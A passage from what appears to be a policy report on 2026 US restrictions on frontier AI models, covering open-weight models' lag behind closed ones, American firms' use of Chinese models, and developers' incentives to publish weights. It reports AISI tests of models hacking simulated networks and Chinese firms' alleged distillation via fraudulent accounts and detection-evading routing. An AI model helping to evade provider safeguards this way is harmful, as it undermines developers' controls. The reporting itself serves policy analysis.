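| Anthropic futures | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | No data | −35.1% |

The American market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sell models much like Moonshot's and have few other businesses, lost the most in July. Alibaba also publishes models, but it has retail and cloud businesses too, and its shares hardly moved.

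The July figures fit Taboga's argument that companies with strong related businesses lose the least from free models. They also suggest that investors saw Kimi K3 as a bigger threat to other Chinese developers than to Anthropic. If that is right, taking American models off the market would leave a Chinese publisher's closest competitors, other Chinese developers, in place.

Two events can't establish much, however. Both fell during earnings season, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies while fighting between the United States and Iran got worse. The percentages are not adjusted for any of this. The study's dates also had to be chosen after the price moves were known. Z.ai's shares had risen by about a third in a single day in June, so some of the July fall may have come from investors taking profits. The Anthropic and OpenAI futures may have had few buyers and sellers,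 which would make their prices less reliable.

### American companies that use Chinese models

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese models. Their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) looks closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three companies gave the committees documents and briefings.

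Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent programmer noticed. DoorDash used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

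Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their use therefore adds nothing to those developers' revenue, and OpenRouter's figures don't include any work the two companies do on their own machines. The committees found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese models on price and performance. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

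House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) has an openly political purpose. The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, announced it with a subtitle accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted". They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have the country build American open-weight models instead. Their other findings, on distillation, Chinese state support and security risks, strengthen the case for those measures. When the committees asked DoorDash for information in the summer, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the request politically driven. Global Times is owned by the Chinese state and has its own reasons to make that criticism.

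The details about the three companies are still fairly reliable, because none of them had a reason to exaggerate its use of Chinese models to hostile lawmakers. But the committees picked companies that were already known or suspected to use such models, so the cases can't show how common the practice is.

The chairmen's comparison with Huawei is weaker. They warn that Chinese models could spread as Huawei's telecoms equipment did, which led Congress to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their prediction that removing the models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. But DoorDash told them it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Only one, which was part of a larger system, might take up to six months. Composer 2 is a better example for the chairmen, because customers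 can't easily replace a Chinese model they don't know they are using.

### Who switches and who pays

Customers with large amounts of simple work have the most to gain from cheap models. Suppose a company summarises 250,000 support calls a day, as Airbnb does, and each call takes 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At the prices above, Fable 5 would cost $7,500 a day and GLM-5.2 about $920, a difference of $2.4 million a year. If both models' summaries are good enough, the company has little reason to pay more. Lindy, a startup that Taboga mentions, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

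Price matters less when the model assists an expensive employee. One programmer estimated that an hour of help with coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The American model cost about twenty times as much, but the difference was only about $9.50. If the programmer costs $60 an hour, the American model is worth the extra money if it saves about ten minutes more than DeepSeek per hour of use. This is probably why usage by people on OpenRouter costs more per token than usage by agents, at 41 cents per million tokens compared with 12 cents in the week of 9 November.

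Some customers pay for things other than the model. Banks, hospitals and government offices often need a supplier that they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded file doesn't come with one. But an American cloud company can provide a contract for an open model, which weakens this advantage for closed developers. Other customers have built their tools around Claude Code or a similar product and would have to rebuild them if they switched. Such habits can change quickly, though. OpenRouter's data show that customers there moved most of their traffic to open models within about six months once those models were good enough for agents.

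Closed developers have thus already lost much of the work that customers give to the cheapest adequate model. Most of their remaining customers have seen the free alternatives and chosen to pay. If the government withheld the newest American model and these customers fell back on older closed models, its developer would lose the premium they pay for the best model, plus any business that went to American competitors. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from its newest model, so outsiders can't tell how large its loss would be.

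Publishing the weights would be a poor way for Anthropic to recover revenue lost to a restriction. If a restriction cost it a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose about $130 million a week. All the open-weight models on OpenRouter bring in about $9 million a week, and their developers get only part of that, if any, after the hosts that run the models take their share. Most companies run open models elsewhere, so the whole market is larger, but Anthropic would need a very large share of it to make up the loss.

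The House chairmen's proposals could make publishing weights somewhat more attractive. If federal contractors cannot use Chinese models, some will look for a good American model to download, and few are currently available. A developer that published a frontier model could sell them hosting and support. It would still have to convince officials who considered the model too dangerous to sell that releasing its weights was safe.

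The same figures give a Chinese developer a reason to want paying customers. Yicai Global notes that Chinese models lead in traffic but earn little from it, because customers still use foreign models for their most valuable work. An American restriction would let Chinese developers compete for some of that work, but only if those customers trusted a closed service run from China.

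## How far open-weight models trail and what a delay does to the gap

Chinese developers can win that work only once their models are good enough for it, and so far they have reached that level some months after American developers. This gap is roughly how long an American developer can sell a model before someone gives away an equivalent, so it determines what share of that time a government delay uses up. Estimates from 2026 put the gap at about three to eight months.

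### Measuring a gap in months

Researchers usually measure the gap by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 17 June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5, a closed model, had already scored 60. The 3.4 months show how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long an open model will take to reach Fable 5's.

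Measuring the gap only on release dates also understates how far open models trail, because the gap grows until the next release. Suppose a developer releases an open model every six months, and each one matches closed models from four months earlier. The gap is four months on release day and grows to ten just before the next release, for an average of seven. With a year between releases, the average would be ten. The actual average is lower because other developers usually release models in between.

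All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. A developer has its own model before anyone else does, so its internal lead is longer, and outsiders can't measure it.

The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. The best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on that index between January and May 2026. The difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April CAISI, using its own tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its British counterpart later found the same model only five months behind on a set of hacking tasks.

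### The British estimate of four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would suit a specialist with ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier.

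AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long task, rather than because it can't hack.

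The resulting lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open model, an advantage that a comparison of single attempts doesn't measure.

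A more important limit of the estimate is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out in or before February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. However, Kimi K3 completed the network attack in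 one of ten attempts, so a model can be far behind the frontier and still be able to break into a small, badly defended company.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch's tests differ from AISI's, so this estimate doesn't prove that the gap grew after July, but it gives no sign that the gap shrank.

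### Tests and practical work

Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on general tests. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it had cut a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and most likely six. He thought the model did better on tests than it would in ordinary use, partly because Moonshot reported every score at the model's maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than rival models use. Moonshot itself said Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

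Lambert also has doubts about combined scores. 4o4-ai's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarises his argument that one number hides which abilities a model has, and that developers adjust their training to raise it. A developer with little money can improve a test score more cheaply than it can improve everything customers might ask for.

The gap may still hardly affect some customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. The gap is close to zero for a customer who needs only those tasks, but it could be longer than any average indicates for one whose work only the newest closed model can do.

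| Who estimated the gap | When (2026) | Open-weight model | Basis | Months behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite of tests | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Best since January | General index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Interconnects | July | Kimi K3 | Judgement | 3 to 5 |
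| Mowshowitz | July | Kimi K3 | Judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The same delay also leaves a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. Epoch AI tests whether models can understand photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. If progress was steady, that lag amounted to about 36 percentage points.

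### What a delay does to the gap

Suppose open-weight models trail public closed models by six months. If the government holds back a closed model for one month, customers can buy it only five months before they can download an equivalent. If the government holds it back for six months, both arrive at the same time and customers have no reason to pay extra for the closed one. Neither delay changes the developer's internal lead. If the developer finished the model a month before the planned release, it has the model seven months before an open equivalent exists.

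A rule that delays every American release by one month would shorten a six-month public gap to five months, and the reduction would not grow with each new model. The restrictions of June and July 2026 were shorter than a month. The 18 days without Fable 5 would reduce the same six-month gap to about 5.4 months, and OpenAI's 13-day preview would reduce it to about 5.6.

The length of the gap also affects whether a restricted developer should publish its weights. In the invented example, rivals caught up after six months, and publishing became the better choice once the restriction lasted longer than 3.3 months. That threshold falls to 1.1 months if the gap is four months and rises to 6.7 months if the gap is nine. Assuming the value of publishing stays the same, a developer with close followers therefore has much more reason to publish when the government stops it from selling.

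These calculations assume that followers keep their pace when American models are off the market. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) dispute this in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They want American companies to slow development, and argue that the important question is how large the gap would be then. Chinese models depend partly on Chinese chips, data and talent, but also on American inputs such as smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. A delay in sales would not affect Chinese talent or data, but it could cut off those outputs.

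If followers lose s months for every month of delay, a gap of g months becomes

g − (1 − s)d

after a delay of d months.

| Delay | Gap if followers keep their pace (s = 0) | Gap if they lose half the time (s = 0.5) | Gap if they lose all of it (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 5.5 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months | 6 months |

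If a ban delays followers by half its length, the restricted developer in the example should wait up to 7.5 months before publishing its weights, instead of 3.3. This is because it would still have something to sell after a long ban, and publishing would give its followers the whole model.

Before Kimi K3, some observers thought that s was close to 1. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, mtslive recalls that there was a good case that open models trailed by six months counted from a closed model's public release, because their makers learned from its answers. On that view, restricting access for two months to do security work would shorten the lead only slightly. mtslive came to doubt this when Kimi K3 appeared only weeks after Fable 5.

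### How much followers learn from American models

The best evidence that trailing developers watch American releases closely comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

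Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, but outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation. Still, MiniMax's quick switch to the newest model is hard to explain unless that model's answers were more useful to it than the old one's. If a government kept a new model off the market, MiniMax couldn't switch to it.

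On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the more specific allegation that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, using an internal system that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, he did not explain how the government knew. The 16 million exchanges aren't evidence for this charge, because Anthropic reported them more than three months before it released Fable 5.

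Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were too few to train such a model, according to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. The June order strengthens that defence, since Fable 5 was on sale for only about half of those days. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and said that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

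The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, then spend much less time refining how it reasons and carries out tasks. A few weeks of Fable's answers could help with the refining. The amount of text also fits a smaller role. If Claude returned 2,000 tokens in each exchange, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in the first stage.

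Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly used Claude's outputs, probably Fable's, but that this far from fully explains the model's performance. He notes in *On Kimi K3* that an unofficial score puts the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Fable had given Moonshot a large boost, one would expect a score above the trend.

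The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the model's weak hacking results as some support for the allegation. This is plausible, since Fable's filters block many hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. But the results may also be weak because Moonshot put more effort into office work and coding, which customers pay for.

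### Countermeasures and the slowdown in late 2026

American companies have tried to stop distillation while keeping their models on the market. Anthropic built software to spot suspicious patterns of requests, tightened its checks on new accounts and began looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Fudan University also describes a White House memo of 23 April and bills in both houses of Congress on distillation.

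These measures seem to have achieved little at first. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times the number it reported in February. A Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

By late November there were signs that the safeguards were having an effect. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed the company's work and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but missed that date partly because of the same safeguards.

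Moonshot's switch suggests that withholding one company's model would slow followers only a little, because they can learn from the next best one. While Fable 5 was off sale in June, they could still use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models. Restricting every leading American model would slow them more, but American customers would also lose the most.

The slowdown is hard to attribute to distillation safeguards alone, because the United States tightened its chip rules at the same time. Since 19 November, foreign data centres have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten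 Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. The new rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Larger companies are slowing down too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said it would train its own on Chinese chips. The latest US restrictions took effect too late in November to explain much of Z.ai's delay, although EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blames them for that as well. Reuters' sources give a more convincing explanation.

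In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026), Ahmed reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. This is a forecast, but the delays make it believable. A developer that trails by six months and releases its next model three months late will trail by nine if American progress continues in the meantime.

On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many weights as the planned GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that is true, more efficient models could make up for some of the missing chips.

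### The forecasts of June

RANE, in its warning about lost foreign sales, was among several forecasters in June 2026 who expected open models to gain on American ones. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. He spoke a week before the order against Anthropic, so his estimate did not depend on any American delay. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos.

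Strait's range of five to seven months, counted from Mythos Preview's appearance in April, would have open models matching it between September and November. GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in mid-October, was out by August. If Epoch AI counted back from that release, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from February or earlier, before Mythos Preview. Strait's range was therefore about right for the gap at the time, but open models were slow to repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

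Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on general tests in July, but that doesn't confirm the broader forecast, because Moonshot must have done most of the training before the June order and each American delay had kept customers waiting less than three weeks. The later slowdown doesn't refute the forecast either, since it was apparently caused by scarce chips and better safeguards, neither of which required American companies to stop selling their models. If the gap reaches nine months, the government could delay American models by three months and customers would still get them six months ahead of comparable open-weight models, as they did before.

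## What American developers have done under the restrictions

In 2026 the US government restricted frontier models from two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither responded by publishing the weights. Both companies waited, negotiated, sold to approved customers where they could, and put the models on general sale once officials allowed it. Other American companies did publish model weights that year, but the government had not stopped any of them from selling, and none of their models was at the frontier.

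### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic held back a frontier model before the government restricted any. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic therefore offered it only to a small group of organisations in April, through Project Glasswing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives this as an example of a company's own safety policy keeping a model from the public. Ordinary customers could not buy a comparable Anthropic model until Fable 5 launched in June. For about two months, Anthropic gave up most of the sales it could have made and still kept the weights private, though it could expect to sell a safer version soon.

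When the June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days, Anthropic complied and argued for their return. According to The Next Web, the company called the order disproportionate and warned that similar orders might stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Uploading the weights would have badly damaged its case with officials. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models in July, so it had a lot to lose from another fight.

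OpenAI accepted a 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6. By late July, Altman was due to meet lawmakers and the White House to discuss the company's next releases, according to Axios. Releasing a model's weights would have been a smaller change for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI had released the open-weight model gpt-oss a year earlier. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, noted in July that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

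Google provides weaker evidence of how developers respond to restrictions, because the government is not publicly known to have restricted any of its models. Google continued to publish its open-weight Gemma models and sell access to its stronger Gemini models.

The leading American developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. This suggests that lost sales are not the only reason for secrecy, since an old model that few customers still pay for earns little. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, however, because a free old model might still take customers from a company's cheaper current ones.

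In Habibi's theory, a restricted developer with a long lead has an incentive to lobby for limits on free models. OpenAI and Anthropic did warn policymakers about powerful open weights that summer, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness", and Anthropic opposed a ban. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. The bill Anthropic endorsed would bind Anthropic as well as its open competitors, although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

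### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced several delays that no government had ordered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

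The pause on releases is the closest of these to a government sales ban, because Anthropic earns nothing from general sales of a new model during the pause. Publishing the weights would defeat the pause's purpose, since Anthropic can apply filters only to a model it hosts. A developer that stops selling a model because it fears misuse has even more reason not to publish the weights. Anthropic still has future revenue to protect, because its existing models remain on sale and Amodei expects the filters to improve.

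Anthropic has no model to publish until it completes the delayed training. If followers keep their pace, a six-week delay would shorten a six-month gap between public closed models and open ones to about 4.6 months. That is a significant disadvantage for a company preparing to sell shares. But Amodei announced the delays alongside a proposal that all frontier developers wait before using much stronger models to build the next ones, so Anthropic may also hope that its competitors will soon have to slow down.

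### The companies that do publish

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, ten months before the first restriction. It had postponed them because nobody can undo a release of open weights, according to VentureBeat, and it approved them partly because they were weaker than its closed models. But Zhang reports that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Leading Chinese open models scored about the same, which limited how much new danger the release could add. A model's general distance from the frontier is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is in a particular field.

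Nvidia publishes the strongest open-weight models of any American chip maker, and it has the clearest motive, since free models create demand for its chips. It announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, and it quotes Huang calling open innovation "the foundation of AI progress". The largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was due for download on 4 June 2026, eight days before the order against Anthropic. It scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Clauday's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, compared with 60 for Fable 5. Closed models had passed 48 by early March, so Ultra was at least three months behind them on release.

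Nemotron 3 Ultra did worse on programming tasks that a model must carry out by itself. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it 54 per cent on one such test, compared with 67 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But Nemotron ran about three times as fast as comparable open models. Speed matters to customers who run agents all day, and a fast model on Nvidia's hardware also helps Nvidia promote that hardware.

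Thinking Machines, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July. In its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the company wrote that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It expects to make money from Tinker, a service for adapting models to customers' own work. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes this as a bet that businesses care less about having the cleverest model than about having one they can customize. Tinker is a complement of Inkling, as chips are of Nemotron.

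Inkling's training also shows how closed developers' rules affect open developers. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' answers. Sequoia invests in AI startups and would like them to be able to buy the right to train on those answers, but its description of the legal difference is correct.

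Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August. It has 30 billion weights, about 1 per cent as many as Kimi K3, and runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as part of the competition with China, and Meta also wanted to meet demand for AI that runs on people's own devices (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push*, 2026). Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Spark, closed.

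| Model | Release of weights | Distance from the frontier | Main commercial reason to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Weaker than OpenAI's closed models, but close on one biology test | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | At least three months on a general index | Sells chips |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | Behind the best open and closed models | Sells a service for adapting models |
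| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Far smaller than leading models | Wins users on personal devices |

### Whether the August exemption led to new releases

Of these models, only Muse Glimmer came out after the 4 August meeting where officials presented the framework that reportedly exempts American open weights. Nvidia unveiled another model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a week after the meeting. Neither company could have planned and trained a model in that time. Muse Glimmer was also too small to be a likely target of a review for state-of-the-art hacking abilities. When Zuckerberg released it, he called for lower American barriers to open models, so he evidently didn't think the exemption had solved the problem.

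Nemotron 4 is a better candidate, because its largest version is meant to compete with the best open models. But Nvidia had already planned the family by March, when it described a base model it was building with Mistral for Nemotron 4. In August, employees expected the largest version to have at least 1 trillion weights and thought it could be ready by late autumn, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December, Nvidia announced that a different version, Nemotron 4 Super, would come first, in early 2027. The exemption may have encouraged Nvidia, but it did not visibly speed up the company's work.

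Before gpt-oss came out, and roughly a year before Inkling, Murati promised that Thinking Machines would release a product with a significant open-source component.

The exemption may still matter by removing a reason to cancel releases. If the government had required a review of open models, Nvidia might have hesitated to publish a trillion-weight model with strong hacking abilities. This effect is hard to observe because the releases go ahead as planned. Companies that publish open models may also have influenced the officials who wrote the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the alarm about Chinese ones, and by then the industry had been campaigning publicly for nearly two weeks.

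### The industry letter on open weights

That campaign centred on an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3 had just appeared, and the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a later August version lists about 270. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios credits Nvidia.

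The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government for shared training data and tools, and for computing capacity for startups and researchers. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and to punish unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

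Most of the signatories would benefit if more people used open models:

- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing capacity, as do smaller hosts such as CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI.
- Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop open models.
- DoorDash uses Chinese models and would have to replace them if the government banned them.
- Andreessen Horowitz and other investors own shares in startups that build on free models.

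Nathan Lambert's publication Interconnects also signed. These interests make the number of signatures less impressive than it looks, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because both companies depend on selling closed models. According to Masnick, they signed only after their absence had become the story. Signing required little of them, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model and both companies already had an open model family. Thinking Machines had published nearly a trillion weights nine days before the letter's date, yet it is not listed in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, even in the August version. The list of names is therefore a poor guide to which companies will release their best work.

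Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign the letter. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests before release to settle both questions. In June Anthropic had complained that restricting its models would not remove an ability that other models already had. The Next Web found it ironic that the letter's supporters were making much the same argument about open weights in July.

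### The safe-harbour proposal

In October the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed giving closed developers antitrust protection in return for publishing open-weight models. The leading companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. Under the proposal, any company that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

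The liability comes from the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to pause development, for example, might protect the public but would limit what customers can buy. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention.

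The safe harbour would not protect a company from claims by people harmed by a model it had published. Under the theory in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, it would leave the developer's share of expected harm unchanged, although an independent evaluation might stop the most dangerous releases. It would add a new benefit from publishing, whose size depends on how much companies need the protection. Schnabel and Crane support a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation, which gives Miller's view some support. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*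 (2026) and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

The publication deadline matters as much as the legal protection. The hypothetical model earns $100 million a month for six months, so its developer would give up $200 million in sales if it had to publish the model four months after launch. If the published version then earned $100 million through hosting and support, the legal protection would have to be worth at least another $100 million per model to make up the rest. A six-month deadline would cost the developer almost nothing, but by then customers could already download an equivalent model, probably a Chinese one, so the public would gain an American alternative rather than a new ability.

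A government delay could undermine this bargain. If the four months ran from the day the developer finished the model, a two-month review would leave only two months of sales, and the developer might prefer to forgo the safe harbour. Counting from the first day of general sale would avoid this. The requirement for "versions" of models might also let a company publish something small, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep its best model closed. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring only small models, but making their release compulsory, so that outsiders could study scaled-down copies of the largest closed systems.

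Paying developers to publish their models would be a more direct incentive. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital, and wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. In the invented example, publishing at launch is worth $300 million and selling access is worth $600 million. A payment of more than $300 million would therefore persuade the developer to publish even if it were allowed to sell access. No restriction in 2026 changed the calculation by nearly that much.

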